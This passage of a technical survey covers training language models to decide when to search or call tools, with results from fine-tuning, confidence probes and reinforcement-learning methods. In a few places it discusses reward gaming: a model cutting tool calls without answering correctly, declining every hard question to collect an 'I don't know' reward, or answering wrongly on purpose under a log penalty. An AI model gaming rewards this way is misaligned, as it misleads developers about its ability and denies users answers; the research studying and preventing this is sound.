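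The evaluation used average precision, which ranks answers from most to least confident and averages the share of correct answers above each cutoff. Results were mixed on subject areas left out of training. On the ParaRel factual prompts, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3% after this training, against 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored lower, at 74.6% against 78.1%. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't isolate how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

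For another version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement as "unsure", without checking the answers against the key. This version generally scored higher than the original. But, like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model makes consistently, so these get the label "I am sure".

### Guesses imitate the answers to unfamiliar examples

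The labels on unknown questions affect more than those questions. Kang and colleagues argue that a model has trouble learning a separate answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns whatever single response does best across all of them. If U is the set of unfamiliar examples, sᵢ the target for example i and L the training loss, this "blind guess" is the distribution P over responses that minimises

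Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the examples in U

After fine-tuning with the usual loss, the model answers new questions it knows nothing about by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it appears among the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. If 30% of those examples have the answer "B", the model should give "B" a probability of about 30%.

They tested this on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. The familiar questions had evenly spread answers in both sets. On unfamiliar test questions, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set moved towards 25% for each letter. Those from the model trained on the second set moved towards 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was correct.

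The same thing happened with reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as wrong if they were all wrong.

A model trained on correct answers to questions it doesn't know will guess by default on unfamiliar questions. If developers train it to make a search call on those questions instead, it should search by default, although Kang and colleagues didn't test tool calls.

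Training can also fail when the data leaves out questions the model doesn't know. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers. The original plan excluded questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. That left too little variety in the confidence targets, and the training failed. Training worked better with all 2,000 questions, including 893 where the most common answer was wrong. This change came after the first result, so it needs a fresh test.

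### From "I don't know" to a tool call

In principle, developers only need to replace the refusal in the training data with a search query, the search results and an answer based on them. But the best label for a question may also change, because declining makes sense whenever the model is likely to be wrong, while searching makes sense only if it is also likely to help.

Meta built Llama 3's training data for refusals and for tool calls separately. The refusals came from the knowledge test, while the tool-call data started from questions written to need a tool, such as ones about events after the training text ends. To discourage unnecessary calls, Meta added easy maths and trivia questions that were answered directly, even though the prompt said tools were available. This teaches the model which kinds of question need a tool, but it doesn't check whether the model could answer each question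 without one.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did test whether each call helped. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following text easier for the model to predict. The measure was a weighted loss:

L = −Σⱼ wⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next at position j. The weights for the first five tokens after the call are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and later tokens don't count. The filter keeps a call if

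L(without the result) − L(with the result) ≥ τ

The loss without the result is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no response. The threshold τ varied by tool.

In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator call could go just before "29". If the model gives "29" a probability of 2% without the result and 80% with it, and the probabilities of the later tokens don't change, the loss falls by (1/3) × ln(0.80/0.02) = 1.23. With τ = 1, the filter keeps the call. If the model already gave "29" a probability of 40% without the result, the loss would fall by only (1/3) × ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.23, and the filter would drop the call. When only the first token's probability changes, a call can pass this threshold only if the model gave the right token less than about a 5% chance without the result.

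This is a good label for tool use because it reflects both what the model could predict alone and what the tool added. The threshold works much like the cost c in the rule p < a − c. However, the filter uses the correct text and the tool's response, and the trained model has to decide whether to call the tool before either is available.

On three sets of short factual statements with a missing final word or phrase, Toolformer beat the best GPT-J model without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points. Schick and colleagues had set it to start a tool call whenever the call marker was among the ten most probable next tokens, and it called its question-answering tool on 98.1% of the statements. The accuracy gain therefore came from calling the tool nearly every time, with almost no selection between statements.

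### SMART and training against overuse

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid unnecessary tool calls. They built nearly 5,000 training questions that mix steps a model should manage alone with steps that need a tool. For example, to find the newest chip from Tim Cook's company, the model should remember that the company is Apple and search only for the chip. The questions cover maths, facts that change over time and vague requests, and the tools are a code interpreter, a search engine and a way to ask the user for details.

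GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, and wrote a short reason for each decision. Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on these examples. The table compares two of them with the same models before fine-tuning, when the prompt offered tools and let the model decide whether to use them. The last column is the share of all questions where the model used a tool but could have answered without one.

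| Model and questions | Calls per question | Accuracy | Unnecessary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 2.53 → 0.76 | 83.2% → 83.4% | 66.2% → 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 35.6% → 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 3.56 → 0.45 | 55.3% → 59.0% | 30.3% → 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 12.5% → 7.8% |

Neither model was trained on GSM8K, so the training carried over to new maths questions. But the number of calls can be misleading. In the second row, Llama made less than half as many calls on MATH, yet it used the tool unnecessarily on almost as many questions as before. Most of the drop in calls probably came from fewer repeated calls within a question.

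The training data may explain this, because Qian and colleagues discarded every question that needed no tool, so the models never practised answering a whole question without tools. On the questions about changing facts, all five trained models averaged between 1.00 and 1.05 tool calls per question. Qian and colleagues call this nearly optimal because each question needs at least one search, but a model that always searched once per question would have the same average.

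The labels are also the same for every model, so SMART mostly teaches a general policy based on the type of question. This can save many tool calls, but the savings aren't good evidence that the models learned to use their own confidence.

*HARISSA* (2026) uses labels specific to each model, for a system in which a small model on a device can pass requests to a larger one on a server. It fine-tunes the network to improve temporary outputs that predict whether the model's stored answers are correct, then discards those outputs and trains ordinary probes on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning prepares the hidden states for a gate outside the model instead of teaching the model to decide when to pass a request to the server. In the expert-advice experiment by You and colleagues, where the model itself made the choice, fine-tuning reduced costly choices but did not fully teach the rule.

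### Training stated confidence to match a probe

The most direct way to connect an internal signal to behaviour is to train the model on a probe's scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answers were right, then trained the model to state confidence that matched the probe's scores. This second step used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

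Before training, the eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters stated an average confidence of about 95% to 99%. In seven of them, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to do this. The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters, where two-stage training closed 66% of the gap. Even that result required reading the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote.

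The trained confidence also worked on new trivia datasets, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. Cacioli also used it to control retrieval and reports a 2.17-fold difference in accuracy, probably between answers above and below the confidence cutoff. If so, the result would show that the score separates easy questions from hard ones, but it doesn't measure how much searching improves the answers.

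Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did something similar with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their method, Probe-SD, has five steps:

1. Train a probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer.
2. Sample 20 responses to each training question, each with a stated confidence.
3. Replace the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and after the final answer.
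4. Use another language model to remove responses whose wording no longer fits the number.
5. Fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one example, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66, so the training example kept the wrong answer and changed only the confidence.

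Xi and colleagues compared this with training on the share of right answers among the model's own samples. They also tested *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains the final stated confidence on whether each answer is correct, using a version of the Brier score. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows, where the new datasets are three other sets of factual questions:

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, trivia | Calibration error, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
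|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses without changing the confidence numbers left the calibration error on new datasets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores and not from the extra training.

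The share of right answers was a more accurate estimate than the probe's of how often the model would be right on the training questions, but the model learned less well from it. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two kinds of label. Labels that ranked questions by the share of right answers but used the probe's spread of values left the calibration error on new datasets at 0.233. Labels that kept the probe's ranking lowered it to 0.145, most of the way to the full method's 0.113.

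Their explanation is that the probe's ranking reflects information already in the hidden states, which the model can learn to express on new questions. The share of right answers also varies in ways that the hidden states don't encode, which the model can only memorise. If this is right, it supports Karpathy's guess that connecting an existing signal is easier than creating a new one. It doesn't establish what the signal is, because a question's general difficulty can also be read from the hidden states.

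ConfTuner, which doesn't use a probe, had a higher AUROC than Probe-SD on the new datasets, so it may be the better choice for deciding which questions to search on. But it was less consistent. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% of cases for Probe-SD.

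Both ways of using the probe share its errors. Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the trained confidence was also high.

### Internal signal or surface cues

Even if training works, the model may have learned only to recognise questions that look difficult. A model that learned to search whenever a name is rare would do well on many trivia datasets without using information about its own knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in an earlier test of whether models can report on their own hidden states, where classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. It would be useful to run the same control here,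 by training a text-only classifier on the known and unknown labels and checking whether the fine-tuned model does better.

Another test is whether the training works on new subjects, where a cue such as a rare name may stop working. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They used LoRA and an added output, and tested the models on topics that were not in the training questions. Before training, the models stated their confidence as a number, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.04. After training, the added output gave the estimate, and the correlation was 0.73.

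But on science and medical questions, the trained confidence followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely than their accuracy. With M options and H as the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, consistency is

1 − H / log M

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, the probability of the right option, but its consistency is 0.88. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the training and test topics were more alike, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

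The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data. So this training seems to connect confidence to the consistency of the model's own answers, and not only to cues such as rare names. However, consistency is a misleading signal on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

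A third test would hold familiarity constant by using two questions about the same person, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. A model that relies on the name would search for both questions or neither, while a model that uses its knowledge of the fact should search only for the one it gets wrong. None of the training experiments described here ran this test in full. The refusal training by Cheang and colleagues comes closest. Their model refused questions that led to associated hallucinations no more often than questions it answered correctly.

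*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a statistical version of this control on models without such training. The models play a "Delegate Game", in which they can answer a question or pass it on. With surface signs of difficulty controlled for, their decisions were usually more strongly related to the entropy of their original answers than their stated confidence was. This suggests that a decision to get help can contain information that stated confidence leaves out.

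Researchers could also keep the question the same and change what the model knows. If they teach the model a fact it used to look up, it should stop searching for that fact without new training on when to search. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tests a related set-up by moving a LoRA adapter trained to state confidence from one version of a model to another. The transfer worked when the confidence came through the new version's existing output layer, but early experiments with a separate confidence output were less successful. This also matters in practice for developers, because labels such as "unknown" go out of date whenever a model learns more.

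Interventions after training give the most direct evidence that the connection is internal. Cacioli copied hidden states between runs at the position where the model states its confidence. This moved the stated confidence in the expected direction, up or down, about 90% of the time and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Copying hidden states from the middle of the question did no better than chance. The trained confidence therefore depends on information present where the model states it, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information came from knowing the fact or from recognizing a familiar name.

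*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B only to answer or delegate also made its stated confidence better match the uncertainty in its direct answers. Changing the relevant directions in the hidden states shifted the stated confidence and left accuracy mostly intact. This suggests that delegating and stating confidence share an internal signal. The next step would be to make the same change in a model trained to search, and test whether it searches more on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

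## Reinforcement learning that teaches models when to search

Fine-tuning on examples requires a person or program to decide in advance which questions need a search. Reinforcement learning can skip that step. The model tries each question several times, sometimes searching and sometimes not, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. A model could learn this way when a search is worthwhile, and could learn to use its own uncertainty to decide. Whether it learns to do so depends on the reward, and on whether a cue that is easier to detect than uncertainty works just as well.

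### Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search while they reason. Most later methods build on this set-up or are compared with it. The model reasons between two thinking markers and calls the search engine with the kind of search markers described in the first section. Each search adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, placed between two information markers. The model can search repeatedly, up to a fixed limit, and the attempt ends when it writes its answer between two answer markers.

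The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the number of searches, and the prompt allows the model to search any number of times.

Each attempt mixes text from the model with text from Wikipedia. Training normally raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, which here would also train the model to write Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved text out of the loss. Without the safeguards that limit the size of each update, the quantity that training increases is

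(1 / Σₜ Iₜ) · Σₜ Iₜ Aₜ log P(tokenₜ)

Here Iₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones, and the advantage Aₜ measures how much better the attempt did than expected. Excluding the retrieved tokens raised the 7B model's average exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering datasets from 0.343 to 0.431.

For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.304 when a program retrieved passages once for every question, and 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. The gains were smaller for the 3B model. Jin and colleagues trained on questions from only two of the seven datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, so the skill carried over to the other five.

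But better accuracy doesn't show that the model learned when to search. The 7B model searched more as training went on. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later examined its individual steps on four datasets of multi-step questions. They found that 27.7% of its searches were unnecessary because the model could answer the queries from memory. It also made mistakes in 34% of the steps where it didn't search.

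### A known question and an unknown one

A small example shows where the extra searches come from. Many of these methods use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries each of two questions eight times, searching once in four of the attempts and not at all in the other four. It knows the answer to the first question and gets it right all eight times. It gets the second question wrong every time it doesn't search, and right in three of the four attempts where it does.

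| Attempts | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward, 0.1 per call | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 4 without search, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Known, 4 with search, right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 |
| Unknown, 4 without search, wrong | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Unknown, 3 with search, right | 1 | +1.29 | 0.9 | +1.29 |
| Unknown, 1 with search, wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −0.1 | −0.95 |

With the outcome reward, the known question has no effect on training because all eight attempts score the same. The unknown question trains the model to search. Nothing in the reward discourages searching, so the habit can spread to questions the model could answer alone. This is probably why searches increased during the training of Search-R1.

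With a penalty of c = 0.1 per call, the average reward for searching is a − c instead of a, which restores the rule from the first section. The model now gets more reward on average by skipping the search on the known question, and still gets more by searching on the unknown one.

However, GRPO distorts the size of the search penalty. When every attempt at a question is right, dividing by the standard deviation gives attempts without a search an advantage of +1 and attempts with one −1, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.001. This is harmless if the model can tell the known question from the unknown one, but if it can't, it has to treat them alike. Across the two questions, it is right 50% of the time without searching and 88% with a search, so searching is worth a penalty of 0.1. But the average advantage of searching is −1.00 on the known question and +0.73 on the unknown one, so training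 would reduce searches on both. Without the division, the averages would be −0.05 and +0.325, and training would increase searches on both.

A penalty on search calls works much better if the model can distinguish questions it can answer without searching from those it can't. The reward doesn't supply a way to do this, so the model has to learn a feature that separates them, which could be its own confidence or the wording of the question.

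Reinforcement learning can also leave a model calling tools too rarely. GRPO can only compare attempts the model makes, so when a model rarely calls a tool, training provides little evidence that calling helps. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in agents that work with images as well as text. Few attempts used a tool, and GRPO did not increase their number.

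### Penalties on the number of calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls. Their method is called OTC, and it has one version for GRPO and one for an older algorithm, PPO. With m as the number of calls and k as a constant, the factor in the PPO version is

cos(πm / (2m + k))

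They set k to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 for search. A right answer then earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. The model should search once when p < 0.87a. If a = 0.80, the cutoff is 0.69, close to the 0.70 in the first section's example.

The difference is that wrong answers always earn 0, however many searches the model made, so it has no reason to stop searching for something it will never find. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, but the model then raised its score by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

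The GRPO version compares each attempt with n, the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the same question so far. If n is above zero, the factor simplifies to

sin(πm / (m + n))

which is 1 when m = n. If n is zero, the cosine applies. The table compares OTC with Search-R1 on NQ, using base models without instruction tuning:

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, Search-R1 → OTC | Searches per question |
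|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 0.449 → 0.446 | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.399 → 0.444 | 1.70 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 0.403 → 0.355 | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 0.404 → 0.444 | 1.43 → 1.01 |

The first row is impressive, because the model made less than a third as many searches with hardly any loss of accuracy. But all four models ended up averaging about one search per question, so they may have learned to search exactly once every time, which would be a good habit, without learning to choose which questions need a search.

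The 7B model that Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO shows better signs of choosing when to search. It averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.22 on MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. It hadn't trained on either dataset, and it was at least as accurate as Search-R1 on both. But the two datasets look quite different, so the model could have been responding to the style of the question.

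Later papers criticise OTC. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that n depends on the model's own attempts. If every successful attempt uses three searches, three searches earn the full reward, even if one would have been enough. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps n as the reference point but scores efficiency separately from accuracy, as exp(−α|m − n|).

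The other complaint is lost accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty, reports a 14.2% drop for OTC with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model that calls a code interpreter. This seems to be the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% that Wang and colleagues reported on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, so it is a difference of one problem. *AdaTIR*'s own gain of 6.6 points over its baseline, with 44% fewer calls, amounts to two problems.

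### Rewards for using the model's own knowledge

IKEA adds a bonus for right answers that use few searches, along with a small consolation for searching and still getting it wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the formula, where m is again the number of searches:

- Right answer: r₊ · (1 − m / m_max)
- Wrong answer without a search: 0
- Wrong answer after a search: r₋

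IKEA's developers set r₊ to 0.6, r₋ to 0.05 and m_max to 3. If the right answer itself earns 1, the total is 1.6 without a search, 1.4 with one and 1.0 with three. One search then pays when

1.6p < 1.4a + 0.05(1 − a)

With a = 0.80, the cutoff is 0.71. The reward contains no measure of confidence. But judging by the model's own sampled answers, it could probably answer half of the training questions alone and probably couldn't answer the other half. The prompt also stated that zero searches were preferable.

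The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, with searches per question in brackets. The last two columns show searches on PopQA questions that the developers sorted into easy and hard by sampling answers from the 3B instruction-tuned model.

| Model | Search-R1 | IKEA | Searches, easy | Searches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 43.1% | 48.6% (1.10) | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 45.9% (1.64) | 48.4% (1.07) | 1.00 | 1.02 |
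| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 47.9% (1.63) | 51.1% (1.04) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 45.0% (1.85) | 50.1% (0.91) | 0.56 | 1.09 |

Three of the four models searched about once on every PopQA question, easy or hard, even though they were trained with a reward for knowing when to search. Only the instruction-tuned 7B model searched clearly less on the easy questions.

When the developers removed this reward from the instruction-tuned 3B model's training, accuracy was 48.6% and searches rose to 1.86 per question. The reward therefore cut searches by about 40% with no real loss of accuracy. The higher accuracy than Search-R1 probably comes from the choice of training questions or the prompt rather than from the reward.

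Removing only the 0.05 reward for failed attempts that searched had a much bigger effect on accuracy, which fell to 43.2%, with 0.89 searches per question. Such a small reward may matter this much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all attempts at a hard question fail and half of them searched, the rewards are 0.05 and 0, and the advantages are again +1 for the attempts that searched and −1 for the rest.

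*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes related methods, such as FrugalRAG, which trains a model to decide explicitly when to stop searching. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) bases its reward on how much the number of searches varies among correct answers to the same question. It also trains the model to memorise facts it has looked up, so it needs fewer searches later.

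### Rewards that measure need or confidence

OTC and IKEA leave the model to work out which questions need a search. *SAAS* (2026) measures this during training, by having the model attempt questions with search disabled as well as enabled. The reward is

R = accuracy + [1 if fully correct, otherwise 0] · R_search

For questions that the model can answer alone, R_search is −α for every search. For questions that need searching, it is −α for every search beyond a minimum number. If the attempts don't show whether a question needs searching, there is no penalty. These categories are close to the definition of tool necessity in the first section, and the category assigned to a question can change as the model learns. The trained model still has to predict the category from the question.

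*BAPO* (2026) rewards replies of "I don't know" when no attempt in the group answers the question correctly, even with searching. A model could exploit this by declining every hard question, so the method turns the reward off while the model is still exploring, depending on how often it already declines.

β-GRPO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose in *Search Wisely*, puts a confidence score into the reward itself. They take the probability of each token in the model's search queries, including the search markers, and use the lowest one as the confidence of the attempt:

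r = 1 if the answer is right and this confidence is above β, otherwise 0

An attempt that doesn't search needs only the right answer to earn the reward. The researchers started with a 3B model already trained with Search-R1, then trained one copy with this reward and another with the ordinary one. With the threshold β set to 0.4, average accuracy over seven datasets was 0.344, compared with 0.309 for the ordinary reward. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave 0.341 and 0.336. Training from scratch with the new reward didn't work because the model never learned to search effectively.

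The evaluation measured the share of faulty steps rather than the number of searches per question. Unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9% of all searches. The error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

This pattern makes sense because the score is the probability of the query's words, which shows how sure the model is about what to type, not how sure it is of the answer. A model can write "in what country is" and the name of a Brazilian football club with a confidence of 0.99, as in one of the paper's examples, even if it knows nothing about the club. The reward also doesn't penalize a confident search that the model didn't need. It may well improve searching in general, but it doesn't tie the decision to search to uncertainty about the answer.

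A better measure for that purpose might be whether the search helped. *CARE-PO* describes a method called TEPO that scores efficiency by the share of calls that reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. Like the filter in Toolformer, this measure is available only after the call.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, trains stated confidence instead of tool use. The method, called RLCR, asks the model to reason, answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

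R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer with q = 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. Under an ordinary outcome reward, both would earn the same at any confidence, so the model would have no reason to state doubt.

If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

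p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic penalty used to train probes is also lowest at q = p, but it has no upper limit. With it, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model could score better by answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score can't exceed 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that rewards with such a limit avoid this problem.

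The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it a lot and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't been trained on. RLCR also did better than classifiers trained afterwards to estimate confidence.

The same reward could in principle teach a model when to search. If each search carries a penalty c, a well-calibrated model's expected reward is p² alone and a² − c with a search. With a = 0.80 and c = 0.10, the model should search when p is below 0.73. This is a bit more often than under the plain rule, because a more reliable answer also earns a better calibration score. However, the paid-expert experiment by You and colleagues showed that stating a confidence and deciding to search are separate behaviours.

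### Learning to search on the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to call a tool in response to anything that predicts reward in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Spurious Tool Use* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions from NQ, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where code helps. Every factual question included a meaningless cue, such as a source tag that looks like a web index entry. They then added the same cue to maths problems and counted how often the model searched.

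| Cue | Maths problems | Searches without cue | Searches with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Web index tag | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction to put the answer between answer markers | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% |

The largest increase, 39.2 points, came from a tag that contains no information about the problem. Before training, the tag had almost no effect. The answer-marker instruction is a more realistic cue because Search-R1's prompt contains a similar instruction.

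An outcome reward can easily miss this fault. The model's GSM8K accuracy was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it, so the model mostly ignored the useless search results. On the same problems, the answer-marker instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Adding code-like cues to the maths problems in training had hardly any effect on Python calls for factual questions. Yang and colleagues explain that the model made no progress on maths during training, so it had no newly successful habit there to associate with the cue. Its accuracy on factual questions, by contrast, rose from about 45% to 75%. Code-like cues also had little effect when they added them to the factual questions, which means the cue has to fit the tool as well.

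The effect weakened as the cue became less reliable. When 80% of the examples with the answer-marker cue were search questions, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To remove the effect, they had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and used the reward

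R = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (number of unnecessary calls)

With the cue present, searches on maths problems fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, and accuracy was at least as high as after ordinary training with the cue. But maths problems almost never need a search, so this doesn't show that the model became good at judging when one is needed. The judge also assesses whether a "competent model" could answer without the tool, not whether this model could. Like SMART, the reward teaches the model which kinds of question need a tool.

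Reinforcement learning is more likely to connect search to an internal confidence signal when similar-looking questions differ in whether the model knows the answer. In Yang and colleagues' training set, the type of question already predicted which tool would help, so the model could choose a tool without using the signal. In Search-R1's training, nearly all the questions were factual and searching was nearly always rewarded. IKEA comes closer to providing the necessary contrast by mixing easy and hard questions, but only one of four models clearly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

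### Confidence estimates after search training

A developer might instead train a model to search well and add a gate on top. The gate's classifier would need care, because reinforcement learning can break it. In a study from October 2026, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted several confidence estimators to Qwen2.5-3B's attempts before search training, then applied them to the same model after Search-R1. The AUROCs for predicting right answers on NQ were:

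| Estimator | What it uses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Changes when hidden states are disturbed | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | How the answer takes shape across layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | How the answer takes shape across layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Summary features of the whole attempt | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the original model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
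| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The estimators that use detailed information about the network's internals went from among the best before training to the worst afterward, and CCPS did no better than guessing.

Ren and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They first put the original model's search results into the trained model's attempts, and the gap remained. Next they kept only the questions where both models also gave the same answer, and much of the gap remained. Finally they replaced the trained model's reasoning text with the original's, which recovered 52% of the remaining loss for the random-forest version of MICE, 45% for the other version of MICE and only 11% for CCPS.

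The new style of reasoning explains a good part of the failure. The rest may come from changes in the network itself, because the two versions' hidden states fall in visibly different regions of a two-dimensional plot.

How well CCPS transfers after PPO training varies by model. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.420 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is worse than guessing, but 0.655 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.707 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Even when the transfer fails, the signal may still be present, and a new classifier fitted to the trained model might find it.

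One simple measure still predicted right answers after training. Ren and colleagues kept each attempt up to the point of answering, sampled five short answers from there and measured how well they agreed. An average of three such agreement scores had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8, both before and after training. They also used agreement to adapt a classifier to the trained model without new labels. The adapted classifier averaged 0.721 over four datasets, only slightly above the 0.704 of the classifier they started with.

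Refitting a gate's classifier after every round of reinforcement learning is the safe course. The study's estimators read finished attempts, so it doesn't show how much worse a probe on the last prompt token would perform after this training.

### Hidden-state readings as the reward

If hidden states contain information about what a model knows, a developer could also use a reading of them as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze tried this with Qwen3-8B, aiming to stop the model from making up details about people who don't exist. The model had no search tool.

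The scorer is a linear function of one token's hidden state at one layer, and the underlying network stays frozen. It learns from pairs of responses. For each question about a well-known researcher, the preferred response answers confidently and the other denies knowing the name. For each invented researcher, the preference is the other way round. If s₁ is the score of the preferred response and s₂ the score of the other, training raises

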